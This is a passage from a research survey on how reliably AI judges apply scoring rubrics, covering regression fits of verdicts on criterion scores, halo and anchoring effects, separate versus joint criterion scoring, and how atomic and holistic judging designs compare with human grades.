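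Failed parsing is another possible cause, because a missing label counted as "no preference", or a tie. If the failures are random and a tie is close to the judge's average score, replacing a share $p$ of the criterion scores with ties multiplies the linear R² by $1-p$. At a failure rate of 21.3%, a judge's R² would drop from 0.74 to 0.58, still far above DeepSeek-R1-32B's 0.10 to 0.13. The drop would be larger if most answers clearly lost to the baseline, since a tie would then be far from the average score. R² could instead rise if whole replies failed, because all six labels would then be ties and match perfectly. QwQ-32B was missing at most 5.2% of its labels, too few to matter much, yet more than half of the variance was still unexplained.

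### Criteria that move together

The five criterion scores were closely correlated. In one setting, the rank correlation, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that the judges treat supposedly different criteria almost as one.

The range of models and the wording of the judge's prompt probably both raised these correlations. The models in that setting ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. A model that can barely write a coherent answer will lose on nearly every criterion, so even a careful judge would produce strongly correlated scores. The prompt also included the claim that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which links those two criteria directly.

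The correlations between criteria also affect what could cause the unexplained variance. For the example judge that switches between accuracy and clarity, R² is $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two scores. When $r$ is 0.93, switching only lowers R² to 0.965, because the criteria nearly always favour the same answer and the weights hardly matter. So if the correlations hold for individual judgments, changing weights can't account for much of the unexplained variance, and most of it must come from noise or considerations outside the rubric. If they mainly describe averages over many questions, the scores for individual judgments could be much less correlated, and changing weights would remain a plausible cause.

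Feuer and colleagues also asked about correctness, conciseness and style separately. The raw scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that the problems do not come from collecting all the scores in one reply. The stable ranking is weak evidence for schematic adherence, though, because individual judgments can change a lot without changing how the models rank.

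### What the Elo conversion hides

To rank models, Arena-Hard Auto turns thousands of verdicts into one number per model. It treats each verdict as a win or a loss against the baseline, counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one, and fits a Bradley–Terry model. Like Elo ratings in chess, the Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a strength score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other.

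After this conversion, Feuer and colleagues' regressions gave a linear R² of 0.998 and a polynomial R² of 1.000. They argue that the conversion creates an illusion of stability, because the criterion scores had left much of the same judges' individual verdicts unexplained.

Averaging alone can produce this jump. Take a judge whose criterion scores explain only 10% of the variance in its verdicts, and suppose that this 10% reflects lasting differences between models while the other 90% is independent noise. Averaging over 500 questions divides the noise variance by 500, and R² rises to

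$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90/500} \approx 0.98$$

The polynomial figure is even less informative. Each set contained at most about a dozen models, and if each model supplies one data point, a formula with 21 coefficients will fit any data perfectly.

A similar caution applies to Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that Feuer and colleagues also report. It was at least 0.9 for most criteria, but alpha can be that high even when there is little agreement between questions. With 500 questions, it reaches 0.91 when the scores on any two questions have a correlation of only 0.02.

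The hidden noise matters little for a leaderboard, because random errors mostly cancel over hundreds of questions. It matters more for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which rely on the scores for individual answers, so a ranking with an R² of 0.998 is no evidence that the same judge would work well as a reward. Even on a leaderboard, averaging doesn't remove consistent errors. If a judge scores longer answers higher, it will do so on all 500 questions, and the final ranking will include that bias.

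Feuer and colleagues point out that the conversion can also hide circular preferences. In this benchmark, however, the judge compares each model only with the baseline, so the data would not reveal such preferences among the other models even before the conversion.

### A much closer fit on summaries, dialogues and essays

Bhat and Varma's ICML paper *What makes the whole?* also tested whether a judge's overall scores can be reconstructed from its scores on separate traits. It used four models, three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. R² ranged from 0.755 to 0.934, so even the lowest value was slightly above the highest on Arena-Hard Auto.

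The judges' apparent priorities did not match people's. Bhat and Varma compared the traits' order of importance for judges and for humans using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. Ignoring ties, judges and humans therefore put 46% to 60% of trait pairs in the same order, while chance would give 50%.

Part of this mismatch could come from the difficulty of estimating such orders. The usual method, which *ICLE++* (2026) applies to 1,006 essays, is to fit a linear regression and treat the traits with the largest weights as the most important for overall quality. These weights become unreliable when the trait scores are strongly correlated. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) predicted instructors' grades from a DeepSeek model's scores for 3,041 student answers. The model's terminology score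 had a positive correlation of 0.65 with the grades but a negative regression weight (−0.12), because the other scores already contained nearly the same information. The negative weight is therefore not evidence that instructors dislike correct terminology. Likewise, a low tau is good evidence that a judge's fitted weights can't be substituted for human priorities, but weaker evidence about the judge's own priorities.

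### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The most important difference may be that Feuer and colleagues used comparisons while Bhat and Varma used overall quality scores. R² depends on how much the answers differ as well as on the judge. Suppose that the part of the verdict that follows the criteria has a standard deviation of 2 points and that random error has a standard deviation of 1. R² is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If the answers differ half as much, the first standard deviation drops to 1 point and R² drops to 0.50, although the judge hasn't changed. Essays in a set usually range from poor to excellent, whereas a comparison subtracts whatever the two answers have in common, which can leave a small difference and a lot of noise.

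Coarse labels also lower the fit. If a judge followed a weighted sum perfectly but reported only which answer won, the linear R² would be $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, assuming the sums are normally distributed around zero. The five levels on Arena-Hard Auto should reduce R² by less, unless the judge hardly ever uses "much better".

The evidence is mixed on whether the model or the rubric matters more. In Bhat and Varma's data, the structure of the rubric explained 38.4% of the variance in how the judges' scores fitted together, and the choice of model explained only 2.2%. On Arena-Hard Auto, the share of the overall verdict that the criterion scores didn't explain ranged from 26% to 90% across judges that received the same rubric. One of those judges, DeepSeek-R1-32B, often failed to produce the required format, and a wider range of competence among judges would make the choice of model look more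 important.

### A high R² from one impression, a low one from noise

An invented data set shows why R² can't establish whether a judge applies its criteria well. It contains eight answers, each with a true score of 2 or 4 for accuracy and 2 or 4 for clarity. Half are long and half are short, and length is unrelated to either quality. Each judge's entry gives its accuracy score, clarity score and overall verdict.

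| Answer | True accuracy, clarity | Length | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | Long | 4, 4 → 4 | 2, 2 → 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | Short | 2, 2 → 2 | 2, 2 → 3 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | Long | 4, 4 → 4 | 2, 4 → 4 |
| 4 | 2, 4 | Short | 2, 2 → 2 | 2, 4 → 2 |
| 5 | 4, 2 | Long | 4, 4 → 4 | 4, 2 → 4 |
| 6 | 4, 2 | Short | 2, 2 → 2 | 4, 2 → 2 |
| 7 | 4, 4 | Long | 4, 4 → 4 | 4, 4 → 3 |
| 8 | 4, 4 | Short | 2, 2 → 2 | 4, 4 → 5 |

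Judge A shows an extreme halo effect, rewarding length by giving long answers a 4 for everything. Its criterion scores predict its verdicts exactly (R² = 1.00) but are uncorrelated with true accuracy or clarity.

Judge B scores both criteria correctly. Its verdict is the average of the two scores plus a random error of one point up or down. The regression correctly gives each criterion a weight of 0.5, but the squared errors add up to 8 out of a total variation of 12, so R² is only 1 − 8/12, or 0.33. Anyone choosing a judge by schematic adherence would pick judge A.

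Repeating the calls would show the difference. If judge B's errors are independent, averaging ten verdicts per answer cuts the error variance to a tenth and raises R² to about 0.83, while judge A's R² would stay at 1.00. A low R² is therefore much easier to interpret when we also know how often the judge changes its verdict on the same input.

Judge A's problem shows up only when someone changes the answers. Bhat and Varma did this by damaging one trait of a text at a time and checking how the scores responded. They found that overall scores can be highly predictable from trait scores yet fail to respond properly when a trait gets worse. In the invented example, adding a factual error to answer 7 without changing its length would leave all three of judge A's scores at 4.

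A judge may be able to tell the criteria apart even when its scores for them move together. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) warns against inferring a judge's internal distinctions from correlations between its scores, and describes two judges that separated four criteria about as sharply as human experts did.

R² was misleadingly low in one study of human grading. Rao and Callison-Burch regressed teaching assistants' marks on the rubric items they had ticked. R² was at least 0.985 on three exam questions, as expected when graders simply add up the points. It was 0.542 on a fourth, where 13 students had received full marks with no individual criteria ticked because the grader had marked the whole answer as correct. Graders had also adjusted 51 of the 298 scores by hand. The 13 answers are only about 4% of the total, but full marks with no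 criteria ticked produce such large errors that a few can lower R² considerably. The low R² is little evidence of whether those students deserved their marks.

### Newer judges

All four judges on Arena-Hard Auto date from 2024 or early 2025. No published study appears to have repeated Feuer and colleagues' regression on the strongest judges of 2026, so their percentages may not describe current models.

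Cao and colleagues provide the closest measurement, using regressions to predict a judge's overall choices from its separate judgments on 87 attributes. Averaged across 19 judges, the predictions were right on 82.2% of comparisons held out from the fit. Accuracy ranged from 71.8% for a small DeepSeek model to 87.0% for Gemma-4-31B, and was 85.8% for Kimi-K3, the largest judge. If the choices split evenly between the two answers, an accuracy of 82.2% corresponds to an R² of roughly (2 × 0.822 − 1)², or 0.41. On this rough conversion, the fit for current judges is well below the fits that Bhat and Varma report, even with 87 attributes.

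One of the 19 judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, appears to be the model that Feuer and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1-32B, which had up to 90.5% of its variance unexplained. In the experiment of Cao and colleagues, its choices were 82.4% predictable, which is about average. Their method used many more attributes, asked about each in a separate call, ignored attribute judgments that changed with the order of the answers, and dropped ties and unreadable verdicts. Any of these differences could have improved the fit. The contrast suggests that the extreme figure on Arena-Hard Auto depends heavily on the set-up and is not a fixed property of the model.

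Cao and colleagues also found that a judge's choices can improve while its attribute judgments become worse at predicting them. They gave four judges a rubric of six attributes chosen to match the reference labels. The judges' agreement with those labels rose by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, but the accuracy with which their original attribute judgments predicted their choices fell by 2.6 to 3.5 points. A developer who looked only at this predictive accuracy would have rejected the rubric for all four judges.

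## Whether criterion scores are separate measurements

When five criterion scores agree with a judge's overall verdict, they strongly support it if the judge assessed each criterion separately, but add almost nothing if it formed one impression and reported it five times. The invented judge A, which gave long answers a 4 for everything, is the extreme case of a single impression. Most real judges probably fall somewhere in between, and measuring where is surprisingly hard.

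### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their subordinates on separate qualities, such as physique and intelligence, were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves could plausibly be. He attributed this to a "halo", in which the rater's general impression of a person influenced the rating of each quality.

Correlated scores alone do not prove a halo effect, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Suppose half the essays in a set deserve a 4 for both argument and grammar, and the other half deserve a 2 for both. A perfect judge's two scores will have a correlation of 1. A judge that checks only the grammar and copies that score for argument will produce the same scores. The correlations above 0.93 that Feuer and colleagues found on Arena-Hard Auto could likewise reflect either a halo effect or answers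 that really are similarly good on each criterion.

To show that there is a halo effect, researchers need either an estimate of how strongly the scores should be correlated or an experiment that changes one trait and leaves the others alone.

### Twelve AI judges as exam raters

Exam researchers estimate halo by removing the part of the criterion scores that an essay's general quality predicts and examining what remains. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied this method to twelve AI judges in an August 2026 audit, fixing the hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. The judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. Three times per essay, each judge gave a score from 0 to 200 on five competencies in a single reply with no room for reasoning.

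The calculation starts with a model of how likely a judge is to give one score level instead of the level below:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{level } k)}{P(\text{level } k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of essay $n$, $\alpha_j$ the severity of judge $j$, and $\delta_d$ the difficulty of competency $d$. The other two terms adjust for the repetition and the score level. The fitted model predicts a score for every judge, essay and competency. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, divided by the predicted spread. If a judge gives an essay 160 for grammar where the model predicts 120, and 120 for argument where it predicts 80, both residuals are positive. The judge's residual halo is the average correlation between its residuals on different competencies.

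The average over the twelve judges was 0.264, with a range from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The raw correlations were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, so real differences between essays accounted for a large part of them.

If five equally noisy scores have errors with a correlation of $r$, their average is as precise as the average of $5/(1+4r)$ independent scores. If all of the residual correlation is error, the five scores are equivalent to about 2.4 independent scores for the average judge, 3.1 for the best and 1.7 for the worst.

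Whether this is a lot depends on how people do. Sunkavalli first compared the judges with trained raters of two sets of English essays. The raters of one set had almost no residual halo (0.00 to 0.07), while those of the other had 0.26. Four AI judges were above the higher figure and eight below it. But the AI judges had scored Portuguese essays on different traits, so eleven of them then scored the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and a single model covered everyone:

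| | Human raters, modelled alone | Human raters, modelled with the AI judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay set | 0.00–0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07–0.36 |
| Second essay set | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27–0.58 |

The result reversed, and no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. The human raters' halo values rose sharply when the AI judges were added to the model. Sunkavalli therefore warns against comparing halo figures from different calibrations, and considers it unresolved whether AI judges show more halo than trained people. The second comparison was also unplanned and made after the first result was known.

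The size of the panel could explain much of the jump, because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores. Suppose one rater scores an essay two points higher on every trait than the others do. In a panel of two, that rater's scores make up half of the estimate, so they raise it by one point and leave one point in the rater's residuals. In a panel of thirteen, they raise the estimate by only 0.15 points and leave 1.85, so the same rater seems to have a stronger halo. The residuals would be the same if this rater were right about the essay and the others wrong, so residual halo measures how far a judge's private opinion of an essay spreads across the criteria, whether or not that opinion is justified.

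### Anchoring on earlier scores

When a judge writes all its scores in one reply, the first score can influence the later ones. This effect, which psychologists call anchoring, depends on the order of the criteria, unlike the effect of a general impression.

In an early test, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, 2024) asked GPT-4 to score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one reply. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores on the same two criteria.

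That gap is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks, because people gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and a score that hardly varies rarely correlates strongly with anything. There was also no control in which GPT-4 scored the two criteria separately. Stureborg and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect in a second experiment, where they moved coherence to different places in the list and measured how well GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores matched those of experts. Kendall's tau was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. The drop is small, but it suggests that earlier scores made the later ones worse.

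The two newer judges in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored the same collection of summaries with a separate call for each criterion. The researchers split the judges' internal states into features and looked for ones active mostly on summaries the experts had rated well, or mostly on ones they had rated badly. Each criterion had its own set of 42 to 87 such features. Simple predictors trained on these features usually matched the experts better than the judge's own scores did. Gemma's fluency scores systematically disagreed with the experts' (an agreement of −0.42, where 0 is chance), while the predictor reached 0.56.

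The predictors were trained on expert ratings, which the judge never saw, and summaries of the same article could appear in both the training and test data. So the result shows that the information was present, but not whether the judge used it.

### Scoring criteria together or apart

The usual advice is to score each criterion in a separate call. Sunkavalli tested this with six cheaper judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Separate calls reduced the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. By the formula above, five scores went from being equivalent to about 2.2 independent scores to about 3.0. Some of the reduction may be due to separate calls adding independent noise to each score, which lowers correlations without making the judge better at telling the criteria apart.

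Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, found the opposite. GPT-4o compared 377 pairs of answers to search queries on seven dimensions, including correctness, logical coherence, depth of coverage and overall quality. In one set-up it judged all seven in one prompt, and in the other it judged each in a separate prompt. Averaged over the dimensions, the results were:

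| | Together | Apart |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the other dimensions | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Agreement with itself when the answers swap places | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with human judgments | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Gienapp and colleagues suggest that a prompt listing all the dimensions helps the model to tell them apart. Noise could also explain the difference, because GPT-4o's separate judgments were more stable, and less noise means higher correlations. If the underlying correlations were the same in both set-ups and the noise in each dimension were independent, the gain in stability would raise the observed correlations by about 16%, but they rose by 9%. The noise within one prompt is probably not independent, though, so noise may explain only part of the rise.

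Neither set-up separated the dimensions as the crowd did. The crowd's judgments had an average correlation of 0.37 between dimensions, although noise in the crowd's votes could explain part of the difference between the crowd and the two set-ups.

A separate measurement should also agree better with a second measurement of the same quality than with measurements of other qualities. GPT-4o's scores seem to fail this test. When the researchers pooled its judgments from both set-ups, agreement on a single quality was 0.32 to 0.53, while a quality's average correlation with the others in the same set-up was 0.64 to 0.86. The two coefficients are not strictly comparable, but the choice of prompt seems to have affected the scores at least as much as the quality being judged.

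Lower correlations are only useful if the scores also become more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each made about 5,000 criterion judgments on nine sets of human-graded material, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. Only four of the 27 comparisons showed a clear difference. Scoring the whole rubric at once raised accuracy by about six points for both Luna and Gemini on essays by English learners. It lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies.

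The mode still changed many individual verdicts. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of the judgments, Gemini on 11.6% and DeepSeek on 22.6%. Repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample changed only 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts respectively, so noise does not explain all of the changes. The changes seem to have mostly cancelled out, with about as many verdicts becoming wrong as right.

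One of Rao and Callison-Burch's results is consistent with halo, though they did not measure it. On the learner essays, joint scoring lowered Luna's accuracy on cohesion from 44.6% to 32.6% and raised it on syntax from 13.2% to 30.6%. This could happen if the trait scores moved towards a common level, but other changes could also produce the pattern.

Joint scoring seems to degrade weaker judges' scores more than stronger judges'. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared joint and separate scoring for Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, using a majority vote of three stronger models as the correct answer. Joint scoring lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the 3B model more lenient, especially on criteria in the first and middle parts of the rubric, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. A criterion's position in the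 rubric can therefore affect whether a small judge decides that an answer meets it.

Separate calls are therefore a sensible default for small judges, and for anyone who needs a profile of strengths and weaknesses. There is little evidence that they make stronger judges more accurate. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, separate scoring took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini.

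### Predicting verdicts without the answer

Separate calls can't help if the judge's verdicts depend too little on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, apply HealthBench's criteria to answers from four models. They then trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the wording of each criterion, without access to the answers or the conversations. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

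Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone, just as a teacher can guess which exam questions most students will fail before reading their answers. Longer criteria, which often demand more, received more "not met" verdicts. Criteria containing the word "fails" did too. These often describe faults, so "not met" is the correct verdict when an answer avoids the fault.

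Bagaria and colleagues therefore also changed the answers. For each of 493 criteria, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. Their counts imply that the judge passed 59% of the first group and 40% of the second. In 37.7% of the pairs, it passed the answer meant to meet the criterion and failed the other, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected them. Even so, this judge's verdicts depended only weakly on whether the answer met the criterion.

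In another test, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's, and nearly all the others received "not met" both times. These cases are harder to interpret because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose meets neither "recommends a low dose" nor "recommends a high dose".

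The part of a verdict that can be predicted from the wording of the criteria alone matters less for best-of-n selection and GRPO than for comparisons across prompts. All the answers to one prompt are scored on the same criteria, so the wording alone contributes the same amount to each and can't change their order. Across prompts, however, a hard rubric could lower both the criterion scores and a rubric-aware overall verdict, and the two would seem to confirm each other.

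### Explanations that fit their verdicts

Many judges write a short explanation for each criterion judgment, which seems to let readers check that the judge considered that criterion. Zhang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, decide whether each explanation logically supported its verdict. A "met" verdict passed this audit only if the explanation covered every part of the criterion, and a "not met" verdict passed if the explanation identified at least one missing part.

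In seven of eight settings, explanations supported the verdict more often when the judge wrote the verdict first. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the verdict, so a good fit may only mean that the model is good at justifying what it has already written. Verdict-first judging was no less accurate overall, and in five of the eight settings it was the most accurate of the three formats tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its explanation first, mistakes in the explanation can lead to a wrong verdict.

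The audit also tests only whether the explanation and the verdict are consistent. If a judge overlooks the dose in an answer, writes "no dose is given" and marks the criterion as not met, the explanation supports the verdict, but both are wrong.

### What agreement is worth when both grades share a source

A small calculation shows why agreement can be misleading. Suppose a judge's overall verdict and its total rubric score each equal the answer's true quality plus an error. True quality has variance 1, and each error has variance 1.25. In one case, 1.00 of each error's variance comes from a single impression that affects both grades. In the other, the errors are independent.

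| Correlation | Mostly shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Between the verdict and the rubric score | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Between either grade and true quality | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Between the average of both and true quality | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The judge with shared errors looks twice as consistent but is no more accurate, and its second grade adds almost nothing.

Taking the rubric scores from a different model doesn't guarantee independence either. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities rather than text. They collected 84 of its most confident errors on graded scales and compared them with the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had often disagreed about these cases, so some of the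 "errors" may be defensible.

Agreement between a judge's verdict and its own rubric scores is therefore good evidence that its assessment of the answer is stable, but weak evidence that the assessment is correct. Agreement is stronger evidence when the verdict and the scores draw on different information, for example when a program or a person has checked some of the criteria. It is also stronger evidence if, in a test like Bhat and Varma's that damages one trait at a time, only the score for that trait falls.

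## Which signal agrees better with human graders when nothing is optimized for it

A judge's overall verdict and its criterion scores can agree because they share a mistake, so comparing their accuracy requires an outside standard, usually human grades. On fixed sets of answers that were not optimized to score well, neither signal consistently agrees better with human grades. A single score from a judge that sees the whole rubric is often as accurate as a combination of separate judgments. Which signal is more accurate depends heavily on what the grade is meant to measure and how well the rubric captures it.

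### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of judging an answer against a reference. The judge had to label each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. The four prompts contained the same material and similarly detailed instructions:

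- **Answer split:** the judge lists the answer's claims and checks each one against the reference.
- **Reference split:** the judge lists the reference's claims and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- **Both:** the judge does both.
- **Holistic rubric:** the judge considers correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style bias, without listing claims.

Each design used one call, and the judge chose the final label itself, so no formula combined the claims.

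The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each, and each question had two answers. One answer was an exact copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, the other answer was false. For ASQA, whose ambiguous questions have several correct answers, and QAMPARI, whose questions call for a list, the other answer contained only the first half of the correct answers. The labels follow from how Zhang built the answers, so they are not human grades.

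| Dataset | Judge | Answer split | Reference split | Both | Holistic rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 95.5% | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | – | – | 94.5% |
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% | 72.0% |
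| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 86.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | – | – | 81.0% |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 92.8% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | – | – | 99.5% |

The large gaps are all on ASQA and come from the incomplete answers, because every design accepted at least 94% of the exact copies. GPT-4.1 recognized 87% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the reference, 46.5% when it used the holistic rubric, and 16% when it split the answer.

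One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. The incomplete answer gives only the first date. If $A$ is the set of claims in the answer and $R$ the set in the reference, two different ratios describe the match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}$$

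Here precision is 1 and coverage is ½. A judge that lists the answer's claims finds one claim and confirms it, but doesn't check for the missing date because the date is not on its list. Opus 4.6 called this answer supported when it split the answer into claims, and partially supported when it split the reference instead or used the holistic rubric.

The comparison was slightly unfair because only the holistic prompt mentioned completeness, so Zhang also tried an answer-split prompt that asked for it. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78% with this prompt, compared with 88% to 94% for different wordings of the holistic prompt.

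Every prompt asked for the verdict before the lists of claims, so the written lists may not have influenced the verdicts. The results could be different if the judge wrote its lists first.

Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than the holistic rubric on ASQA. Splitting both used 71% to 74% more and was less accurate than splitting the reference alone.

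Splitting the answer into claims worked better than the holistic rubric on TruthfulQA, where the task is to spot a false claim. This was true for all four judges, though clearly for only two. In one case, the false answer is that you have to drive on the right side of the road, but according to the reference, the side depends on the country. Opus 4.6 rejected the answer when splitting it into claims but called it partially supported when using the holistic rubric.

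Most rubrics resemble the reference split because their criteria list in advance what a good answer should contain. They can catch an answer that omits something on the list, but a false statement that nobody anticipated may not fail any criterion. For example, an answer could include an invented drug interaction without losing a point under the bicarbonate rubric.

### A looser standard reverses the ranking

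Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand for factual correctness. These labels matched the original ones except on nine incomplete ASQA answers, which Zhang accepted as supported. One of them gives only the date when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covers its earlier passage by Congress.

Those nine changes reversed the order of the designs for all three judges tested. With Opus 4.6, splitting the reference went from 59 correct verdicts to 50, the holistic rubric from 55 to 52, and splitting the answer from 53 to 54. After the changes, splitting the answer beat the holistic rubric by only one or two answers, and a single person did the labelling, possibly knowing the judges' verdicts. But the reversal follows from the definitions, because accepting a correct but incomplete answer is a mistake only if the label measures coverage rather than accuracy.

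A strict standard can also reject many ordinary answers. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 new answers to ASQA questions, and judges that split the reference into parts accepted only 19% to 36% of them as complete. Nobody checked how many were complete, so the judges may have been right. But many of the references contain more than a reader would need, and a judge that requires all of it will reject useful answers.

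### Human grades for essays, biology answers and jailbreaks

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared AI judges with human graders on four kinds of material. In the simplest method, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one score (implicit aggregation). Two other methods split the task. For student essays and attempts to make chatbots do harmful things (jailbreaks), a model broke the rubric into weighted subcriteria. For biology answers and logs of AI agents ordering DNA, the judge checked each rubric item in a separate call and software added up the results.

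The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scale, with the range across five models.

| Material | One score, whole rubric | Split into parts | Models that did better with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 11.9–13.6% | 13.6–18.0% | 0 of 5 |
| Jailbreaks | 9.8–14.6% | 19.6–38.7% | 0 of 5 |
| Biology answers | 12.0–26.3% | 13.6–15.5% | 3 of 5 |
| DNA-ordering logs | 3.8–10.5% | 7.6–13.1% | 0 of 5 |

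The three exceptions were the smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5% with separate items, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. There were only 48 biology answers, so most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt.

The poor results for subcriteria may reflect this way of building them more than splitting in general. The researchers tuned the weights on synthetic examples and suspect the weights fitted those examples too closely. Jailbreaks are also an awkward case, because the main question is whether the chatbot complied. Dividing that question into nine subcriteria could easily push clear cases towards the middle of the scale.

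Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had more success with detailed criteria. In their system, RULERS, a model turns the rubric into a 20-item checklist that stays fixed for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supplies quotations that software checks against the text. A regression then uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the human scale.

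They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and which penalizes each error by the square of its size. RULERS beat a direct overall score in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four models. The direct scores, however, had no adjustment to the human scale. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also gave the other methods that adjustment, known as calibration:

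| Material | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | Ordinary checklist, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

After calibration, the ordinary checklist agreed with human graders about as well as a single score did, so splitting the judgment into parts does not by itself explain the success of RULERS. RULERS may have done better partly because it supplied a score for each trait, which let the calibration regression learn from human grades how much each trait should count. The other methods supplied only one number. Cao and colleagues likewise improved agreement by learning new weights for a judge's attribute judgments.

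Hong and colleagues removed the fixed checklist, the quotations and the final matching of score distributions in separate tests. Each removal lowered agreement on the argumentative essays by 0.02 to 0.05, less than the standard error. None of these tests removed the learned trait weights, which also take data to learn. With only 50 human-scored summaries, RULERS reached an agreement of 0.28, compared with 0.36 for a calibrated direct score.

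### When a rubric turns judgment into counting

A rubric can lower accuracy even when the judge gives a single score. In *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, score students' short answers to ten questions. It scored them without a rubric, with the experts' rubric, or with a rubric it had written itself. A stronger model then used the scoring errors to revise the instructions for writing rubrics, keeping a revision only if it improved agreement with human scores on a separate set of answers.

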